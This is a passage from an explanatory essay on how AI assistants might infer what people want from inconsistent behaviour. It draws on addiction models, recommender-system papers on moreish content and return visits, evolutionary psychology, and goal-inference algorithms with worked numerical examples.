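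The model-free system can fail in a similar way. Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and someone then poisons the cheese. The model-free system stores how good pressing the lever has been, but not what the lever produces, so it goes on favouring the lever.

Muehlhauser thought that people might, on reflection, reject the outputs of these two systems as approximations that take less computation than proper planning. Human choices are too inconsistent to fit a single utility function, but the model-based system may have one that the other two obscure. He offered this tentatively, since nobody knew how the systems interacted or whether the model-based one used a coherent utility function. Counting only the model-based system's outputs as what the person wants would also be a normative assumption.

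Muehlhauser reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI alignment, who found the idea suspiciously convenient. Yudkowsky imagined someone announcing that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" The objection has substance because planning requires some measure of how good each outcome would be. In Dayan's account, that measure depends on the animal's motivation, so cheese is worth more to a hungry animal. A person with no affection for their friends could plan a visit well and still see no reason to go.

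One reader worried that people might get much of their enjoyment from instinct and habit, so a world built to match their plans might not be much fun. Muehlhauser replied that people would, on reflection, want minds that took pleasure in getting what they wanted. That would solve the problem by changing people, which is a drastic thing for an assistant to help with.

There may also be no hidden function to find. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv point out that anyone can immediately tell a car is better than an orange, but most people would struggle to put an exact value on the orange. They argue that the brain can settle preferences in many ways without calculating a value. If so, someone could plan carefully and still have no complete ranking of outcomes for an assistant to recover.

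### Cues that trigger a mistake

Bernheim and Rangel's advice to ignore choices made near drug cues rests on a narrower claim than Muehlhauser's. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premises that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that addicts understand their susceptibility and try to manage it.

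*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) describes an earlier version of the model, in which a person is always in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode they consider all their options and the consequences, including how using the drug now would affect their chance of entering the hot mode later. In the hot mode they always use the drug, whatever their preferences, because familiar cues have fixed their attention on the drug and the high. The more they have used it, the more likely the cues are to trigger the hot mode.

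Several facts about addiction fit this model. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts, plausibly because they met fewer familiar cues at home. Some addicts call their drug use a mistake even as they take the drug. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink.

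An assistant can infer from precautions like these how much someone wants to avoid a relapse, which it can't infer from their drug use. Suppose an ex-smoker would enjoy an evening at the pub 3 units more than one at home, but has a 30% chance of smoking at the pub and a 5% chance at home. If they know these odds and stay in, they are giving up 3 units to lower the chance of a relapse by 25 percentage points, so avoiding a relapse must be worth at least 3 / 0.25 = 12 units to them. An assistant can learn little about Bob this way, because he takes no precautions.

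In a related account of craving, Berridge and Aldridge distinguish *decision utility*, which is how strongly someone is drawn to choose a thing, from *experienced utility*, which is how much they like it once they have it. They attribute cue-triggered cravings to a change in decision utility. An ex-smoker who smells smoke may therefore want a cigarette far more than a moment earlier, without expecting to enjoy it more.

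Bernheim and Rangel give a better reason to discount a choice than its speed. They identify specific circumstances in which a specific mechanism fails, and they support this with evidence from outside the disputed choices. They also accept that mental shortcuts are often efficient, as when the smell of a barbecue turns someone's thoughts to lunch.

### The user who keeps scrolling

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies a similar idea to people who spend hours on an app and regret it. It compares the platform to a well-meaning party host who, like the smart pantry, keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips that a guest may wish someone would take away. In the paper's model, the platform also aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what they do.

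The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else they could do in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that they are still interested.
- p is the chance that an item leads them to the next one automatically, before they have thought about leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

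Once the user has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to them, but they leave only when an item fails to draw them on automatically. They view an average of 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items with interest and gain v − W from each. They then view an average of p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs them W. So

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

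The user knows roughly how sessions turn out and doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows some results when v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.667 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
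| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third. Users view seven items in both, but they gain 3.5 from one session and 0.5 from the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions will lengthen until users suddenly quit. The longest sessions come just before users quit, when they gain nothing.

The best level of moreishness can be above zero, because more moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. The user's net benefit then peaks at 3.5, when p is 0.5. Sessions are longest when p is about 0.86, where the benefit is again zero.

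Session length can also mislead when viewers aren't acting on impulse. A repair tutorial that could fit in one short video might be spread over ten, and a viewer who needs the repair will deliberately watch them all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item.

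The number of suggestions on the screen matters too. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of catching someone's impulsive attention, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. A longer list also gives more good options to a user who is choosing carefully, so the best length depends on the content.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to find out what kind of content it has. It could survey users about how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths, or check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. It could also insert a reminder to take a break. If many users leave as soon as they see the reminder, they were probably staying on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this inference depends on the designer's idea of what a reminder does, which the data can't supply.

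Their model also assumes that the deliberate preferences are the person's "actual" ones. The same sessions could also come from a user who loves scrolling and sometimes resolves to stop out of needless guilt. The reminders would make that user worse off.

### Judging content by whether people come back

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) proposes that platforms estimate how much users benefit from their return visits, instead of from clicks or viewing time. The idea is that a moreish session may bring someone back within hours, but this effect soon fades, while the effect of a useful session lasts a long time.

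They describe a user's visits with a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events:

visit rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over past visits, s is the time since each visit, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. On average, a session triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. Both numbers depend on how well the session's content matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes. These two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, with β₁ assumed to be larger.

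Agarwal and colleagues used decay rates of 4 for impulse and 1 for usefulness in most of their tests. Suppose time is measured in days and a session has α₁ = α₂ = 0.25. Right after the session, impulse adds 1 to the visit rate and usefulness adds 0.25. A day later, impulse adds only about 0.02, while usefulness still adds about 0.09. So a visit the next day is better evidence than a visit ten minutes later that the session was useful.

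Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough data, only one combination of decay rates and tastes fits the pattern of visits. The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates and that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Many real recommenders would break the second condition, because they update after every visit.

The method was tested only on simulated visits generated from the paper's own model. It recovered the simulated user's tastes and chose items with the highest possible benefit. A recommender that served the impulsive and considered tastes equally achieved only about half that benefit when the two were even slightly opposed. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not distinguish the two tastes.

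The simulation also had far more data than any one person could provide. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, which someone who opened an app twenty times a day would need about 140 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but this requires assuming that those users want the same things.

The proof separates effects that fade quickly from effects that last. Calling the lasting effects "utility" is a further assumption. Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning to something that doesn't serve their long-term goals, and they don't model long-term addiction. The method would probably count decades of regular visits to a tobacconist as a sign of great benefit. It could also undervalue a video that teaches someone to fix a tap so well that they never need another video. Agarwal and colleagues expect the method, averaged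 over many users, to be right more often than clicks, and they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return tend to go together.

Later work on recommenders builds on this proposal. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) draws on both this paper and the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, and *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026) keeps the two-system language. But a recommender can have a fast part and a slow part and still learn only to predict clicks. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) takes a more direct approach by letting people control their recommendations in ordinary language. Someone could ask for less celebrity gossip, so the system wouldn't have to infer this from months of visits.

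### Are there really two systems?

The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the division into two types of thinking is a myth. People usually describe fast thinking as unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and effortless, and slow thinking as the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh objected that these features don't reliably occur together. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts their analysis of the bat-and-ball problem. People can't stop "10 cents" from coming to mind, so the answer is uncontrollable. But it comes to mind only if they are trying to solve the problem, so it is also intentional.

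Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that contemporary theorists had already rejected the view being criticised. Evans and Stanovich define the two types by whether a process runs by itself and whether it needs working memory. By that definition, the "10 cents" response can be fast thinking even though it serves a goal.

The reply defends the theory but makes it less useful to an assistant. If fast thinking can serve a person's goals, its speed doesn't show that it conflicts with them. De Neys himself has since criticised two common assumptions of dual-process models, in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2022). One concerns how people switch between the two kinds of thinking. The other is exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation can produce certain responses. If intuition can produce them too, an assistant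 can't use response times to sort a user's choices into mistakes and preferences.

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the models of addiction and scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues say they use the names "system 1" and "system 2" mainly because they are evocative, and draw more on economic theories of people whose preferences change over time. Their equations assume only that there is some chance the user continues automatically. Muehlhauser's proposal depends much more on a clean division between processes. One of his readers doubted that such a division exists, because people's plans often include steps they take only because those steps worked last time.

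### When the plan is the mistake

Deliberate choices can also misrepresent what people care about. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes a mind in which an unconscious part that seeks health, sex, status and power controls a conscious part with goals of its own. This is a deliberately simple model, not a finding, but it describes a real possibility. A man who explains at length why he wants to become a lawyer may mostly want his father's approval, and may have come up with the reasons afterwards. An assistant that trusted the best-argued choice would help him apply to law school even if approval was what he mostly wanted.

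Precautions can be misleading too. Someone whose family has taught them to be ashamed of being gay may resolve to resist their feelings, avoid places where they might meet a partner and describe each lapse as a mistake. Their behaviour would look much like that of the ex-smoker who stays away from the pub. Bernheim and Rangel (2005) warn in *Behavioral Public Economics* that once governments can overrule choices about drugs in the name of people's "true" interests, choices about literature, religion and sexual orientation could be next. They therefore want strong scientific evidence that the process behind a choice has malfunctioned. Such evidence exists for addictive drugs, but shame about a desire doesn't provide it.

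In the same paper, Bernheim and Rangel criticise economists who routinely side with a person's long-run preferences against their short-run ones, but they also offer an argument for doing so. Suppose that someone, like Alice, wants on Tuesday to put off a chore until Wednesday, though on other days they would judge it better to do it on Tuesday. If an adviser combines the person's preferences from many different days, Tuesday's preference is only one of them, and the result comes close to the long-run view. Bernheim and Rangel show that this holds for a large class of ways to combine the preferences, provided the person's time horizon is long enough. Someone who thinks that Tuesday's preference should have special authority over what the person does on Tuesday could still reject all of these ways of combining preferences.

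Affection is the hardest case for the rule that deliberate choices show what people want. Suppose a user asks an assistant to hold all calls until six so they can finish a report, but at four sees their sister calling and answers. Answering was an impulse, but it may express what they care about better than their deliberate plan did. The assistant can learn more from what they do next. If they ask it to hide incoming calls completely tomorrow, answering was probably a lapse. If they ask it to let their sister's calls through from now on, the mistake was in the plan.

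## If people run on evolved habits, what do they want?

The impulse to come when a sister calls for help is ancient. Evolutionary psychologists explain such impulses as *adaptations*, inherited mechanisms that are widespread today because they helped people's ancestors reproduce. On this view, a person is an *adaptation-executer*, a creature that carries out behaviours that once served reproduction, without pursuing reproduction as a goal.

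The term comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), where John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Fitness here roughly means success in leaving descendants, including those of close relatives. Natural selection built these adaptations over many generations, but it can't adjust what one person does on one afternoon. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They think it is useful to ask what mechanism, if any, makes her like salt, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when people lived by hunting and gathering. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt helps her have more children.

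Some of these mechanisms probably pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. But Tooby and Cosmides are sure that none pursues the goal "have as many offspring as possible", and they doubt that any computing system could.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that when behaviour still helps people to reproduce, this is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism behind it. They include conscious planning, which they say sorts new situations into categories that evolved for old ones. This is a reason to doubt any argument that plans reveal a person's real wants because they are free of evolutionary history. Tooby and Cosmides think biologists mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's because natural selection works by feedback, as goal-seeking minds do.

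The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* describes the field as a narrow research programme that looks for mechanisms suited to hunter-gatherer problems, such as choosing a mate or remembering where edible plants grow. Claims about what a particular taste evolved for are inferences, because nobody can observe how Pleistocene people chose their food. The claim that people don't pursue reproductive fitness is much better supported, since millions use contraception.

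### Three answers about sugar

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to food in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the foods they most needed and had most trouble finding. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, but the taste hasn't changed. Yudkowsky points out that if taste tracked fitness, people who got too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

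An assistant that wanted to know why someone eats chocolate could therefore arrive at three different answers.

| What the assistant goes by | What the person "wants" | Advice about the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution's "goal" | More descendants | Avoid it if gaining weight would mean fewer dates |
| The old function of the taste | Calories when food is scarce | Save it for a famine |
| The present craving | Something sweet | Eat it |

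The first answer is no guide to anyone's interests, because an assistant that followed it consistently would also try to stop the user from using contraception. The second describes a problem that most people in rich countries no longer have. The third is at least something the person feels, but it also leads people into binges they regret.

Yudkowsky separates all of these from what eating chocolate means to someone, which he leaves to that person's moral philosophy. He likes the taste, wishes chocolate did less harm, and would be happy if somebody redesigned either the chocolate or his biochemistry. The history of the taste explains why he has this problem, but it doesn't help him decide what would count as solving it.

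The fact that a want evolved doesn't show that it is a mistake. Parents' urge to protect their infants evolved, just as the taste for sugar did, and few parents would want an assistant to correct it.

### The blue-minimizing robot

A more radical conclusion is that people don't really have goals at all. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It rolls forward, scans the scene and fires at any area that is blue enough. Anyone watching would say it wants to rid the world of blue things.

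Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot fires at the hologram instead, without effect, every time it enters the room. Next he fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera. The robot does nothing to stop him, and from then on it shoots at yellow things.

An observer could still say the robot has a goal by adding conditions, so that it wants to minimise whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, or bending a curve through every data point until it explains nothing. An observer can already predict everything the robot does from its short program, and Alexander calls it a "behavior-executor". If anyone wanted to destroy blue things, it was the people who built the robot, perhaps to fight enemies in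 blue uniforms.

Steiner made a similar argument about the thermostat, which seemed to want a warm house until somebody blocked the vents, and he extended it to people. In the ancestral environment, Steiner himself would behave as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. Add Doritos, and he eats those instead, so an observer has to say that he wants things that taste good. If someone pumps heroin into his brain, he will behave as if he wants more heroin, and the observer can predict this only from anatomy and chemistry. Each description works within a range of environments. As the range widens, the descriptions refer less to wants and more to mechanism, and Steiner denies that any one of them gives a person's true values.

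The Doritos example is a weaker challenge to the idea that people have wants than the heroin example. "He wants things that taste good" still describes a want, and it covers more situations than the description it replaces. Only the heroin forces the observer to stop describing him in terms of wants, because it acts directly on his brain. Most people would say that the drug had changed what he wanted, not that he had never wanted fruit.

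Alexander's later essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* also describes people as more capable than the robot. Simple animals evolved fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, while more complicated ones evolved drives, such as hunger, and have to work out how to satisfy them. When Alexander was hungry, he worked out that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, which his genes did not specify.

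### When the assistant can change the surroundings

A description of someone's wants may hold only within a range of environments, and an assistant can take the person outside that range. Suppose apples score 6 for nutrition and 7 for taste, while roots score 3 and 2. A model in which people want nutrition and one in which they want taste both predict that people will eat the apples, so an assistant using either model would buy apples. Then the assistant finds a snack that scores 1 for nutrition and 9 for taste. It would still buy apples under the nutrition model but would buy the snack under the taste model, and people's past choices between apples and roots don't show which model to use.

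Steiner borrows a comparison with train lines that share a track for several stops and then separate. Asking which line the passengers wanted before the split may not help, because they had not yet had to choose.

The assistant also influences the evidence it receives afterwards. If it stocks the kitchen with the snack, the person will probably eat it, and the new record will seem to confirm that they wanted taste. If it stocks only fruit, the record will support the other model. So an assistant can't justify changing someone's surroundings by what they chose after the change. It has better evidence if it asks beforehand, makes changes the person can easily undo, and trusts its model less the more the new surroundings differ from those it learned the model in.

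Supermarkets and delivery apps have already filled people's surroundings with snacks, so an assistant that changes nothing isn't neutral either. A person might reasonably ask it to undo some of that.

In *The AI is the model*, Steiner explains why an assistant couldn't extract a person's values once and hand them to a separate planning program. People care about things like duration and change, so their values would have to be written as a score for every possible history of the world, a list nobody could construct or use. The planner would have to keep consulting the model of the person, and Steiner expects the two to become so entangled that no separate part of the system contains "human values".

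### Habits as good shortcuts

Other researchers look at people's odd habits and find less to correct. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort. They define the best mental shortcut, or heuristic, for a situation as the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost of thinking]

among all the heuristics that a person's brain can carry out. E stands for the average over what might happen, and u is the value of the result.

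One such shortcut is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's name for taking the first option that is good enough. In Lieder and Griffiths' example, someone who hopes to win at least $5 takes the second of seven gambles because its payoffs range from $5.50 to $9.75, and never looks at the remaining five.

We can work out when this is worthwhile. Suppose seven restaurants are open, and dinner from each is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $10 to a particular person. They can find out how much only by reading the menus, and each menu takes 45 cents' worth of effort to read. If the best dinner so far is worth y dollars, the next menu has a (10 − y)/10 chance of offering a better one, which would be worth (10 − y)/2 dollars more on average. The expected gain from reading it is the product, (10 − y)²/20. When y is 7, the gain is 45 cents, the same as the effort of reading,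 so the person should order the first dinner worth at least $7.

| Method | Average menus read | Average value of dinner | Cost of reading | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order without reading | 0 | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Stop at the first dinner worth $7 | 3.1 | $8.30 | $1.38 | $6.93 |
| Read all seven menus | 7 | $8.75 | $3.15 | $5.60 |

The person who stops early gets a dinner worth 45 cents less a night than the person who reads every menu, but comes out $1.33 ahead once we count the effort of reading. An assistant that knew this person's tastes could read all seven menus for them and find the $8.75 dinner. It would help by saving them effort, and it wouldn't need to assume that they had been searching badly.

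The same approach can explain some famous biases, such as anchoring. *Pause before action* describes a model by Lieder and colleagues in which a person starts from some number and repeatedly considers small changes to it, tending to accept those that make it more plausible. Someone with little time stops after a few changes, so their estimate is still close to the starting number.

Lieder and Griffiths think that people get good shortcuts for most decisions from evolution, learning and childhood development, without having to calculate them. They say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal, and they present their theory as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people. In certain tests of perception they cite, people fall short of the ideal in an unexpected way, by collecting more evidence before they decide than the best trade-off between speed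 and accuracy would require.

A related theory, *ecological rationality*, puts more emphasis on the environment. As Lieder and Griffiths describe it, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others hold that people use simple rules that exploit the structure of natural environments and ignore most of the available information. For example, choosing the busiest restaurant works well in a town where the diners know the food, but badly at an airport where none of them do. When the rule fails, an assistant could tell the person that the crowd is waiting for a delayed flight, since they may need that fact rather than better reasoning.

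Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether these theories could provide a principled way to separate people's values from their errors, which behaviour alone can't provide. In theory, researchers could treat many biases as optimal in some range of ancestral environments and use this to judge which accounts of human planning are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this looks extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't.

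The objection applies to the formula's u, because somebody has to decide what it measures. If u measures reproductive success, a craving for sugar was an excellent shortcut, but an assistant can't learn from that whether the person eating the chocolate is making a mistake. In the restaurant example, u instead measured what the dinner was worth to the person. People can also learn shortcuts during their lives that serve their own aims. The theory can then help explain how someone pursues those aims, but it can't reveal what they are, because the researcher assumed them at the start.

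### People can question their wants

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, responded to Alexander's essay by imagining a more capable robot that plans ahead. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and acts to reduce the number of blue ones. But the world isn't such a grid, so Dai asked what the robot wants.

A reader, steven0461, replied that the robot certainly doesn't care what it really wants, but people do, because they can think about the question. If asked, a person can say that they have some guesses but don't know, and would like to defer to a smarter version of themselves. On this view, an assistant should put the question to the part of the person that thinks about such things, rather than work out what their behaviour seems to aim at and do it more efficiently. Dai agreed, and said that our actual values come from our being philosophers.

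Other readers raised objections. One pointed out that people's philosophical views differ much more than their basic desires, so assistants that relied on those views would serve very different values. That reader's own philosophy gave considerable weight to basic desires anyway. Another described a robot that gives a thoughtful answer about deferring to a wiser version of itself, then immediately resumes shooting at blue things.

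In a similar case from Alexander's essay, the robot has a separate module with human-level intelligence, which notices that the robot is now shooting at yellow things and feels horrified and ashamed. The module has no control over the laser, so the robot keeps shooting. People must differ from this robot in that their reflection sometimes changes what they do, since the robot reflects too. Some smokers quit, and some people give up meat after hearing a good argument about farming. When someone's reflection has never changed what they do, as with Bob's wish that he had never started smoking, an assistant has less reason to be sure that it expresses what they want, though they may simply be unable to act on it.

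Jessica Taylor gave another argument that people want things. If someone is building an AI system and wants something from it, then they want something. In Taylor's imaginary conversation, one speaker says that humans don't want things, so it would be bad to build an AI that assumes they do. The other asks what "bad" means. The first replies that it means failing to lead to what the people involved collectively want, and then can't explain what "want" means.

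Steiner answered that people do want things in the ordinary sense. But he said that he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible, and that an AI would have to cope with that. Taylor thought some of these models might be better than others, and suggested studying how the brain weighs them against each other.

Taylor's argument shows that it is inconsistent to say both that nobody wants anything and that we ought to build a particular kind of assistant. It is less useful for finding out what a given user wants, because it establishes only that the builders want something. A company that wants its users to spend more time on its app may want something quite different from what those users want.

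### Inferring one want from another

A person's wants may also be more orderly than the robot comparison suggests. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show this through his behavior. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, feels the same way, because he infers it from other things the cousin probably values, such as health.

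De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes x that o makes more or less likely, according to the person's own beliefs. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the simple version of the impact reduces to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

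His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If a sore arm is worth −1 to her, getting the vaccine is worth 5. If she learned that she was already immune, getting the vaccine would be worth −1, and she wouldn't get it.

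An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm given only Miriam's choice might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will wash her hands in flu season, and it might book her a second injection. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a 2026 paper, makes a related point about how goals combine, using the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. They still go for practice runs but lengthen them gradually, and they start stretching if they learn that it prevents injuries. By contrast, Alexander's robot will keep firing at a hologram even if it learns exactly how the projector works.

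This structure also helps with the three answers about sugar. Miriam's belief that the vaccine prevents flu connects one of her wants to the other. No such belief connects a child's love of sweets to having descendants. That connection comes from the history of the species, so an assistant that traced a person's wants through their beliefs would never reach evolution's "goal".

The method still depends on getting the basic values right and on people calculating in roughly this way. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience in support, but Hayden and Niv dispute that the brain needs to calculate values at all. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an assistant should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health.

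### A test for goals

When does it make sense to describe behaviour by its goal? Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea that people choose between ways of explaining a system into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a *device*, which responds to each input according to a fixed rule, or as an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. The observer begins with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

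P(agent given behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals the observer considers, with some allowance for error, and D is the same average over all the device rules.

A falling stone is easy to describe as a device. Saying that it wants to reach the ground would still leave its curved path unexplained. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo just reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

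Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions contained four goals, one for each balloon. The device rules set each move based on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules without random error. The scores below are the negative logarithms of G and D, so a lower score means a better explanation.

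| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

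For the straight path, the unrounded scores differ by 6.85, which gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of a goal. The 66-step path shows that behaviour can be far from perfect and still be easier to explain by a goal. The path that changed direction counted as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to switch. Without switching, its agent score was 92.1, and it would have counted as a device's.

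The result therefore depends on which descriptions the observer includes. Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wanted to avoid them, but this goal wasn't on the list of four. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is relative to the observer. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective, because it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. An assistant shopping for a person who reaches for chocolate needs to answer the same question.

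Looking inside a system might not reveal what it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. These did no better than chance, which shows that the same goal can take many different internal forms. The networks were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the result doesn't rule out finding goals in a brain or a larger network.

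If someone orders a takeaway at seven every night, describing them as a device that follows the rule "at seven, order" fits the record perfectly. Describing them as having a goal becomes useful when circumstances change. If the app stops working and they walk to the restaurant in the rain, the assistant has good evidence that they wanted the food. If they make toast instead and don't seem to mind, the orders were probably more of a habit.

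## How do assistance algorithms infer goals from faulty behaviour?

Even when a person clearly has a goal, an assistant must work out which of their actions serve it and which get in its way. It can't tell from behaviour alone, so every algorithm that infers goals from faulty behaviour starts with an assumption about what causes the faults. Researchers have tried several such assumptions.

| Where the algorithm puts the error | How it might explain the nightly takeaway |
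|---|---|
| A bias named in advance | They give too much weight to whatever is immediate |
| False beliefs | They think dinner takes two hours to cook |
| Limited planning | They never think far enough ahead to buy ingredients |
| An unknown process, learned from data | They decide as they did on other evenings, when the assistant knew their goal |

Some algorithms also track several possible explanations of a person's behaviour while they help. Most of this work dates from before 2025, and researchers tested nearly all of it on simulated people or in small games, where they knew the right answer.

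### Naming the bias in advance

The most direct method is to build a known bias into the model of the person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency that made Alice put off her paper. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain.

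Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to someone when they eat it and −6 one step later, while a café is worth 5 on arrival and 5 one step later. In total, the café is worth 10 and the doughnut 4. The person divides any value that is d steps away by 1 + d. At the start of the walk, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut counts for 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the café for 5/6 + 5/7 = 1.55, and they set off for the café. The shortest route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut counts for 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café for 5/3 + 5/4 = 2.9, so they go in.

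Evans and colleagues call this person naive for not foreseeing the temptation. A sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The algorithm compares many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee temptation and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to walk the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule. From the naive path, it infers that the person either acts very randomly or is naive. If they are naive, they must value the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that they would have walked past the shop.

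In one test, the simulated person went out three times and ended up at the doughnut chain twice and the café once. A model without discounting infers that they prefer doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought so. The human judgments support the model only weakly, because their 7-point margin of error includes an even split.

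In another test, people explained a single path in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One person suggested that the walker hadn't known about a closer branch of the chain. The model gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation. All three fit the path, so an assistant that had seen only that path shouldn't choose between them with much confidence.

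Human agreement is also an imperfect standard, since people can agree and still be wrong, and Evans and colleagues listed finding an alternative among their priorities. Their algorithm treats the undiscounted total as the person's preference. That is a normative assumption, and the same walk would fit someone who just cares more about the present.

### Putting the error in people's beliefs

A driver who skids on an icy road may have braked correctly for a dry one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an algorithm based on this idea. It assumes that people choose nearly the best action given their beliefs about how the world works, and that those beliefs may be wrong.

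The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It watches a person do tasks whose goals it already knows.
2. It searches for a set of beliefs about how the controls work that would make the person's acts nearly optimal.
3. When the person presses a button in a new task, it uses those beliefs to work out what they expected to happen, then does whatever will bring that about in reality.

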